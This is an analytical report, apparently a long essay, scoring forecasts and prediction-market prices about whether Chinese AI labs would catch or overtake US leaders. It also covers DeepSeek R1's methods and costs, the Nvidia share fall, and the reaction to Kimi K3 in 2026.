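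Only 14 people answered, and their forecast fits badly with another on Metaculus. That one put the difference in compute between the largest models of non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries at 3.1 × 10^25 operations at the start of 2030. If the follower trails by 11.6 months and compute grows fivefold a year, the difference is about four fifths of the leader's compute. The leader's largest model in 2030 would then have used only 3.9 × 10^25 operations, less than half as many as the run that the first question uses as its starting point. Forecasters had probably not checked one answer against the other, so neither number deserves much weight.

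Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025) was open for one day in March 2025. The 32 forecasters gave a 65% chance that a Chinese model would be ahead of Anthropic's models at the end of the month, and one was, so the forecast scored 0.25. The forecasts varied widely, with the middle half between 30% and 81%, although R1 had been within a few points of the best American model, OpenAI's o1, in February.

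Metaculus's own score for the crowd is worse than the displayed 65% forecast implies. Its baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the answer that came true, so a 50% forecast scores zero and a 65% forecast scores about +38. The site shows −28.7, which corresponds to a forecast of about 41%. The most likely explanation is that Metaculus scored the crowd at a different moment from the one it displays. If so, the crowd leaned towards "no" when it was scored, and its Brier score was 0.70.

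### Which company would rank first

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, asks which organisation will lead Arena on a given date. Its question *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) opened on 6 December 2024, when OpenAI was first, and was about the ranking on 14 November 2025. Google was first on that day, and the crowd's last forecast gave it a 93% chance. That forecast scored under 0.01, but the score is weak evidence of foresight because Google was already leading four days earlier.

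The crowd did much worse earlier in the year. The site ranks forecasters by subtracting the crowd's median score from their own, and the best of the 67 got −0.52. Since no score can be below zero, the crowd's median score must have averaged at least 0.52 while that person was forecasting. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the six answers would have scored 0.83.

The list of answers also changed. In December 2024 it named five American companies and put everyone else under "another organization". By May 2025, after R1, a new version of the question had a separate answer for a Chinese organisation. The table shows the crowd's forecasts for two later dates, taken several months before each.

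| Organisation | First on 22 May 2026 (forecast in December 2025) | First on 13 November 2026 (forecast in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 52% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 13% | 13% |
| xAI | 7% | 14% |
| A Chinese organisation | 6% | 10% |
| Another organisation | 3% | 2% |

Good Judgment Open's December forecast would score 1.08, worse than giving every option the same chance, if Anthropic was first on 22 May. Anthropic probably was first, since it led in March, according to Stanford HAI, and in June traders thought it very likely to be first at the end of the month. In the month before the December forecast, the crowd had cut Anthropic's chance by 8 points and raised Google's by 6.

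The January forecast turned out better. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard in the week of 13 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. The forecast in Good Judgment Open therefore scores 0.44. The crowd favoured Google for both dates, and Google was leading when the November question opened. Since the lead changed hands in between, the crowd seems to have been backing the current leader more than predicting the next one.

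The low probabilities given to a Chinese organisation look reasonable on both dates. The best Chinese model in that November week, Kimi K3, ranked 20th, 39 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Market prices for a Chinese model in first place

Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* pays out if a Chinese company's model has the highest score on Arena's overall text leaderboard at any check before the end of 2026. A tie does not count. Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, reported that Polymarket, where traders bet with cryptocurrency, priced the contract at 8% on 18 May 2026 (*Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, 2026). By mid-June, people were buying "yes" at six or seven cents.

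These prices were based on very little trading. Only $10,800 had changed hands by 18 May, and Orrery warned that small orders could move the price. By mid-June, 195 traders had traded $25,000 in total, according to Polymarket. Of the latest 25 trades, 14 were for less than $10 and the largest was for $164. Traders had put about 75 times as much as that total, $1.9 million, into a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June.

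The price also overstates the chance somewhat. A trader who is certain that no Chinese model will lead must still lock up money until December to collect a dollar. If that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who paid more than about 97.6 cents for "no" in mid-May would have earned less than that. An event with no chance of happening could therefore trade at about two cents, so the 8% price might have implied a chance of about 6%.

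A similar contract had an earlier deadline and a looser rule, paying out even for a tie, according to Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* Polymarket showed it at 2% in mid-May, with about $235,000 traded. Together, the two contracts' prices implied that most of China's chance was in the second half of the year, when Kimi K3 was released.

K3 took first place in July on Arena's ranking for front-end coding, as AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) reported, but this did not win the contract for traders who had bought "yes", because the contract follows the overall text leaderboard. Fortune described the same result as an Arena benchmark ranking K3 the best model available, which could have misled traders who relied on the news. At the end of November, K3 was still the best Chinese model on the text leaderboard, in 22nd place, according to IT之家. Only a new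 Chinese model that gained about 40 points in December could now turn the contract to "yes".

Polymarket traders knew that Moonshot's K3 was coming, because in June they were already betting on whether it would be released by the end of the month. But they misjudged its strength. In another contract that month, on which Chinese company would rank highest on the text leaderboard at the end of July, traders gave Alibaba a 66% chance, Z.ai 22% and Moonshot 5%. They had put only about $6,000 into that contract. By November, Moonshot had the highest-ranked Chinese model, three points ahead of Alibaba's.

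In a larger Polymarket contract, the chance that Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion by the end of the year fell 11 points to 67% the day after K3 appeared, 陳 reports in *連鎖反應！Kimi K3發布後Anthropic年底IPO估值預期降11% 月之暗面急暫停C端新訂閱*. This is a forecast of Anthropic's value, which can fall if a cheaper competitor takes customers, even if Anthropic still has the better model.

In August 2026, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange, and an eight-member panel disagreed about which company would lead LiveBench's coding average on 31 December. Traders priced the contract for Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while the panel's median forecasts were 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was two points ahead of OpenAI's best model at the time. The traders may have given more weight to that lead, and the panel more to the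 chance that OpenAI would release a new coding model in the remaining four months.

Kalshi's rules also leave out some possible winners. K3 was ninth in August with 81.45 points, but Smaug-Agentic, a version of K3 that the American company Abacus.AI had trained further, was fifth with 82.47. Kalshi had no contract for Abacus.AI, and all nine of its contracts would become worthless if an unlisted company won. The panel gave an unlisted company a 9.5% chance of winning. If Smaug-Agentic won, an American company would lead with a mostly Chinese model, which the usual question about countries does not allow for.

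### The State of AI Report's yearly predictions

Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, publishes about ten predictions each autumn in its *State of AI Report* and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026), published on 8 October, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded so far. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The team gives no probabilities, so its calibration can't be measured, but this record suggests that a new prediction from the team has roughly an even chance of coming true. The team finds that its misses are more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war within a year. The prediction missed that deadline but had come true by 2022.

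In October 2024, the month the RAND question opened, the State of AI Report team predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. The team's *The Calls We Got Right* counts this as its most difficult correct prediction, because DeepSeek's R1 did so within three months. State of AI cites DeepSeek's own figures, which put R1 ahead by only 0.6 points on one mathematics test, 0.9 on another and 0.3 on software repairs. That was enough to make the prediction correct, but R1 would have surprised most of RAND's forecasters.

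The grade for the next year's prediction about China is harder to defend. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) worded the prediction as "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." In an essay written before the grading, the team said the result had to cover broad ability, not just a narrow subtask, and survive routine updates of the leaderboard.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marks the prediction as a hit based on Kimi K3's first place in web development, while noting that the lead was neither overall nor sustained. Web development is a subtask, and K3 had fallen to 19th on that leaderboard by mid-November. The team defines a partial hit as a prediction that points the right way but fails a specific condition. Regrading this one as a partial hit would lower the score for the 2025 predictions from 45% to 40% and barely change the overall record.

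*2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), an earlier review on LessWrong, called the team's grades for the previous year tough but fair. It quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the team could have claimed seven or eight out of ten instead of the five it gave itself. The K3 grade therefore reflects a loosely worded prediction more than general leniency.

### Expert panels and the speed of progress

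Expert surveys have included fewer questions about which country leads. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters, covered security and geopolitics in one of its 2026 rounds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the next spring round, covers AGI, task length and AI's effects on society, and its main findings include nothing on the gap between countries. Brandt and Segal surveyed 350 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, about the distribution of frontier AI in 2035. Almost all agreed that the future of frontier capabilities is highly uncertain, which is a fair answer but can't be tested against later events.

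These panels do show whether forecasters tend to misjudge how fast AI improves overall. In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year, the longest software task an AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours on METR's scale. METR measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

A survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, gives a more mixed picture for 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts, made about a year ahead, with the results:

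| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters greatly underestimated hacking ability and revenue, and overestimated progress on software repairs. Even if they had consistently underestimated AI progress, that would not show that people underestimate China, because the gap between American and Chinese models can stay the same when both improve faster than expected.

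### Whether the errors lean one way

The first three rows below are yes-or-no forecasts about a Chinese laboratory getting close to the leaders, and the last three are about a Chinese model taking first place on Arena. The scores for Good Judgment Open treat the Chinese answer as a separate yes-or-no question.

| Question | Forecast for "yes" | Outcome | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: in Arena's top three within a year | 30% | Yes | 0.98 |
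| Metaculus: a frontier lab in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Metaculus: ahead of Anthropic in March 2025 | 65% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Polymarket: first by 30 June 2026 | 2% | No | below 0.01 |
| Good Judgment Open: first on 22 May 2026 | 6% | No | 0.01 |
| Good Judgment Open: first on 13 November 2026 | 10% | No | 0.02 |

The first group of forecasts doesn't prove a bias towards underestimating China. Forecasters gave the three events an average probability of 59%, and all three happened. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated and independent, that would still have happened about one time in six (0.30 × 0.83 × 0.65). The outcomes were also not independent, since R1 settled the RAND question and had already lifted a Chinese model close to the top before the question about Anthropic opened.

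The second group's low forecasts for first place were right every time, but all three questions were about the same leaderboard in the same year, so a single Chinese model holding first place for long enough could have reversed all three results. Also, when a question forecast at 6% resolves "no", that result is almost as likely if the true chance was 15% as if it was 1%.

Forecasters lost some potential evidence because the leaderboards changed. In May 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question, *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring* (2025), about DeepSeek's best score at the end of that year, but an administrator later voided it. R1 scored 60 when the question opened, but the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. A forecaster could therefore have predicted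 DeepSeek's progress perfectly and still been wrong about the score.

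## DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released two models within about a month and published how it built each one. V3, released in December 2024, is an ordinary language model that answers straight away. R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with further training that taught it to reason in writing before answering. V3 was the larger engineering achievement and the source of the famous cost figure, but the public and most investors took notice only after R1.

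### How DeepSeek built the two models

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token to a few of the model's many specialised parts. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It reports results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

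DeepSeek made R1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. As the company explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them, for example against a known solution. The training then gave each answer an "advantage" by comparing its reward, r, with those of the whole group:

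A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without human-written examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek added readable examples and ran further rounds of training to produce R1.

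### R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. These are the tests for which it had scores for both:

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2% | 90.2% |
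| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Codeforces | Contest programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Little-known facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 each won five tests, but R1's wins were narrower. AIME has 30 problems a year, so R1's lead there was less than a fifth of one problem. Its largest lead was 2.5 percentage points, while o1 led by 8 points on code editing and 17 on little-known facts. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was behind on factual knowledge.

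DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) accused DeepSeek of leaving out tests on which R1 did not lead. This is wrong, since DeepSeek's paper includes five such tests. Epoch AI made the milder point that developers tend to publish the tests that suit them, and guessed that o1 was slightly better overall.

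Arena's voters also rated R1 and o1 similarly. On 24 January, the two models shared first place with an experimental Google model on a version of the ranking that corrects for style, such as the length and formatting of answers.

### What the $6 million paid for

The often quoted training cost of about $6 million is for V3. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It stated in the same passage that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

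| Item | Cost | Part of the $6 million? |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | $5.328 million | Yes |
| V3: training on longer texts | $0.238 million | Yes |
| V3: post-training | $0.01 million | Yes |
| R1: reinforcement learning and its data | $0.294 million | No |
| Research, experiments and salaries | Not published | No |
| Servers (SemiAnalysis estimate) | About $1.6 billion | No |
| Running the servers (SemiAnalysis estimate) | $944 million | No |

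Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating even the training run. Epoch AI checked the claim from V3's design. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek's cluster could have completed the training run in the stated time at about 23% of its theoretical speed, which is not suspiciously high. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting.

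DeepSeek's January paper did not give the cost of turning V3 into R1. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out to hide how many chips it had, and Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000 in a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. That figure corresponds to about a twentieth of V3's chip-hours, but it again leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

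DeepSeek could run those experiments because it had far more chips than it used to train V3. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of that total.

A fair comparison with American models has to use the same kind of cost for both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took. Stanford's estimate of Llama's cost, $170 million, is 30 times V3's cost. The dollar ratio is larger mostly because Stanford's estimate implies about $5.50 per chip-hour, whereas DeepSeek assumed $2.

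Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that even the true saving was in line with the existing trend in training costs. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year, and that V3's lower ability compared with Sonnet accounted for roughly another factor of two. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. If Sonnet cost $40 million, an eighth is $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot check what Sonnet cost, but the fourfold rate is well within the range of independent estimates.

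### Whether forecasters could have foreseen R1

DeepSeek had released models since 2023 and had already published most of the methods behind R1. V2, from May 2024, introduced the memory-saving method that made V3 cheap to run, and DeepSeek described its form of reinforcement learning in a paper the same year. According to the V3 report, published in December 2024, V3 had learned from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models", so readers could know that DeepSeek had a reasoning model nearly a month before the company released R1.

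Readers could also have estimated how well R1 would perform. On AIME 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 79.2%, which showed how much reasoning training could add. DeepSeek's V3, the starting point for R1, scored 39.2%.

Few forecasters put these facts together. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a Chinese model a 30% chance of reaching Arena's top three, and the State of AI team predicted that an open model would beat o1 without saying whose. Specialists had followed DeepSeek more closely. Patel and colleagues had been writing about it for months, and Amodei wrote, though only after R1's release, that Anthropic had taken notice of V3 when it came out.

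Picking out DeepSeek in advance was harder than it looks now. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counted 302 registered generative AI services in China in January 2025. In the autumn of 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have expected some Chinese laboratory to match o1 within months, and DeepSeek became the obvious candidate after V3.

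Forecasters could also have known one reason R1 matched o1 so quickly. OpenAI had previewed o1 only in September 2024, and every company was still spending very little on the kind of training used for it. Amodei explained that at such an early stage, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings large gains, so several companies with a strong base model could catch up cheaply. He called this temporary situation a "crossover point". On this view, R1 caught up with o1 when doing so was easiest, and the small gap in January 2025 was a poor predictor of the gap later that year.

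### The fall in share prices

Share prices hardly reacted for several days. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on Sunday 26 January, and public discussion peaked the next day, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). That Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $593 billion in value, which Recorded Future calls the largest one-day loss in American history.

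Fortune (2025) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also tumbled. The closing prices are less dramatic. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, compared them with those of the previous Friday:

| Share or index | Change, 24 to 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% |
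| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Nvidia's shares regained part of the loss the next day. Within a year, the American market had more than made up the roughly $1 trillion it lost, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted*.

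These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns that they occurred during an earnings season and do not isolate the effect of R1. An event study tries to isolate that effect by estimating how each share would have moved without the release. Zhao's preliminary paper, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), uses the Fama-French three-factor model, which predicts a share's return from the return of the whole market, the difference in returns between small and large companies, and the difference in returns between shares that are cheap and expensive relative to the company's assets. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this prediction. Zhao added up the abnormal returns for the six trading days from 21 to 28 January.

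AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao then counted how often each of the remaining companies had mentioned generative AI in its 2023 and 2024 earnings calls. Those that had discussed it gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, or about $200 billion in total. To check whether other news, such as that month's tariff discussions, had caused this, Zhao sorted companies by how often they mentioned tariffs instead, and the effect disappeared. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would become cheaper, which is bad for its suppliers and good for its users.

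### What a fall in chip shares forecasts

Nvidia's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, which depend on how many chips the whole world buys. If a company could train a leading model with a small fraction of the usual chips, the planned spending on data centres might be unnecessary. Investors would have had the same worry if that company had been in California. Investors who believed that China was about to take the lead by buying enormous numbers of chips would have had a reason to buy Nvidia shares.

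The other share prices fit this reading. If investors had expected American laboratories to lose their lead, shares in the companies that own or part-own them should have fallen, but Meta and Amazon rose slightly and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, fell only 2%. This evidence is limited, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares and their backers have large other businesses. Still, people who cited Nvidia's fall as proof that China was overtaking the United States were attributing to investors a forecast they had not made.

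The timing of the fall was also odd. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December, but investors didn't sell in response until late January, after more people had learned of it.

The forecast that demand for chips would fall did badly. Patel and colleagues noticed within days that the price of renting H100s was rising. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later. Use of AI grew much faster than efficiency reduced the need for chips. Customers of the marketplace OpenRouter used 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion a week in July 2026. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Amodei, who called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", had predicted that companies would spend any savings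 on training better models.

Selling in January 2025 may still have been rational. A 17% fall is what we would expect if investors saw a modest chance that demand would collapse, and events with a modest chance of happening often don't happen.

### Forecasts of the American lead after R1

R1 changed what many people said about China, but their revised views ranged from claims that the US lead had vanished to claims that it was about to grow. Most of these claims can be checked against published measurements from the following eighteen months.

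The day after the crash, Nusca (2025) wrote for Fortune that DeepSeek was undermining the perceived dominance of American companies, and some commentators went on to say that China had caught up. Stanford's measure, the most favourable to this view, put the American lead close to zero in February 2025. The lead had grown again by March 2026, so people who expected it to stay that small were wrong.

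Journalists compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that made Americans fear in 1957 that they had fallen behind. Unlike Sputnik, R1 came after a similar American achievement, by OpenAI. Recorded Future thought the "missile gap" was a better comparison, because American leaders had feared a Soviet lead in missiles until satellite photographs gave them reliable figures in 1961. The Sputnik comparison was better as a forecast of how Americans would react. Recorded Future put large American companies' planned spending on AI in 2025 at over $320 billion, and they planned to spend even more in 2026, though spending was already growing before R1.

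In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote that it was "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two", even with very aggressive export controls. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, summarised his reasons: DeepSeek's innovations were real, Chinese companies were smuggling chips, and Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million AI chip dies (the silicon pieces inside chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

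Allen has been right so far about the size of the lead, since neither Epoch AI nor CAISI has measured a gap of a year or more since R1. But this was a safe forecast, as Epoch AI's widest gap since 2023 was only 14 months. The part of the forecast about aggressive controls is untested, because Washington relaxed some of its rules in January 2026. Lim's article opens with a different claim, that an American advantage was unlikely to last more than a few years. That claim cannot be judged before about 2028.

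In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that the gap was shortening, but judged that China was unlikely to overtake the United States for good by 2030. In 2026, Epoch AI and CAISI measured gaps at or above the top of that range, and the gap had not steadily shortened. Recorded Future had relied on Elo scores, which tend to show smaller gaps between models than difficult tasks do. After R1, Epoch AI had guessed about six months by comparing V3 with American models, and that guess has held up better.

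Sceptics thought that R1 had changed prices more than capability. Patel and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4o, which V3 had beaten, was from May 2024, and that OpenAI had already shown results for o3, a much stronger model than R1. Amodei judged V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older, counting from when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap is six months if counted from that model's release in June 2024.

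R1 cost users $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to a more efficient model. Customers did not switch to cheaper models immediately. The closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later. By July 2026 their share had fallen to 23%, although they were handling nearly 40 times as many tokens as in the week of R1's release. Chinese and other open models had improved a great deal by then, so R1 alone does not explain the shift.

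Amodei expected the gap between US and Chinese models to grow once companies began spending heavily on reasoning, as did Patel and colleagues. That forecast was right for 2025. R1 had matched o1 about four months after o1's preview, but by December the best Chinese model was eight months behind on Epoch AI's scale. It was wrong, or at least early, for the first half of 2026, when the gap narrowed somewhat. DeepSeek's releases fit the forecast well. Its next major version, V4, came 15 months after R1, and CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind.

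Amodei also forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected both the United States and China to have such AI if China could get that many chips. Otherwise, he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. ChinaTalk estimated that China had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in April 2026. But these were spread across many companies, and Amodei's forecast was about whether a single company could use millions.

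Amodei already looks too confident about smuggling. He thought that $1 billion of chip purchases could stay hidden but that $10 billion would be hard to hide, and he valued DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. At Amodei's price, those chips would be worth about $13 billion.

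## Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the months after

Eighteen months after DeepSeek R1, another Chinese startup, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models and revived the argument about whether China had caught up. Government testers, at least, responded faster than they had to R1. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models eight months after R1, whereas UK AISI and CAISI published results for K3 within a week.

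### Kimi K2 and GLM-5.2

Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup's low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025) reported that the newsletter Interconnects took it as evidence that R1 had not been a one-off and that China was nearing "the absolute frontier" of performance. The writer Azeem Azhar compared K2 to Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which proved that Sputnik had not been a fluke. Both were right that strong Chinese models would keep coming, but the frontier was further off than Interconnects suggested, as the best Chinese model was still eight months behind on Epoch AI's scale in December 2025.

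The next warning came on 16 June 2026, a month before K3, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters. CAISI (2026) later judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that software developers around the world were already using GLM-5.2 and that it worked almost as well as the top American models at a lower price.

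Forecasters who followed these scores could see that Chinese models were improving quickly, but few expected the next jump so soon or from Moonshot. Polymarket traders had thought Alibaba and Z.ai far more likely than Moonshot to have the top Chinese model on Arena at the end of July. A week before K3 appeared, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected China to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

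### What Moonshot released

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. Like DeepSeek's V3, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) states that changes to the design, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. K2 was a year old by then, and even low estimates put ordinary efficiency gains at around threefold a year. If the company's figure is right, K3's capability came more from its size than from an unusual breakthrough.

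K3 was also expensive for a Chinese model. It cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for its predecessor, K2.6. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated an average cost per task on its index of $0.32 for GLM-5.2, $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. R1, by contrast, had cost users less than a twentieth as much per token as OpenAI's o1.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

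Outside testers soon published two prominent results. On Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, where users compare web pages and other interfaces that the models build, K3 came first with 1,679 points, according to The Decoder. Fable 5 had 1,631. By Arena's formula, a 48-point lead means users would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came third with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The company rated it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

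### The verdicts of the first week

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. Policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and the article suggested that this gap had collapsed. Both rankings it cited came from user votes on Arena. The text was more cautious than the headline, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which could restore some of the lead.

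Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" two days after the release. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes his estimate that the gap had shrunk from the usual six to eight months to "a matter of weeks". Interconnects was more restrained this time, estimating that the gap had shrunk "from the debated 6-9 months to something shorter, say 3-5 months".

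David Sacks, the former AI czar, who still advised President Trump on technology, called K3's results "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that federal agencies were under pressure to approve models before release, and that five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed safety tests. Sacks wrote that America would lose the AI race if it tied itself up in such rules, then told Axios that it would win if it kept to Trump's policies. His forecast is conditional and has no date or measure, so later results can hardly refute it. Sacks had argued for light regulation long before K3.

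Others thought the reaction was overblown. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called it an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one that followed R1. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quote Max Weinbach of Creative Strategies, who considered K3 a good model but preferred OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because Luna made things up less often. Weinbach also pointed out that K3 needs server racks costing $4 million to $6 million each, so few companies could run it themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 might be about as good in practice as expected for a Kimi model of its size.

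Opinions varied much as they had after R1, and people again judged overall ability from a few favourable tests. Axios and Fedasiuk did so even though Moonshot had said in its announcement that K3 was behind.

### The fall in share prices

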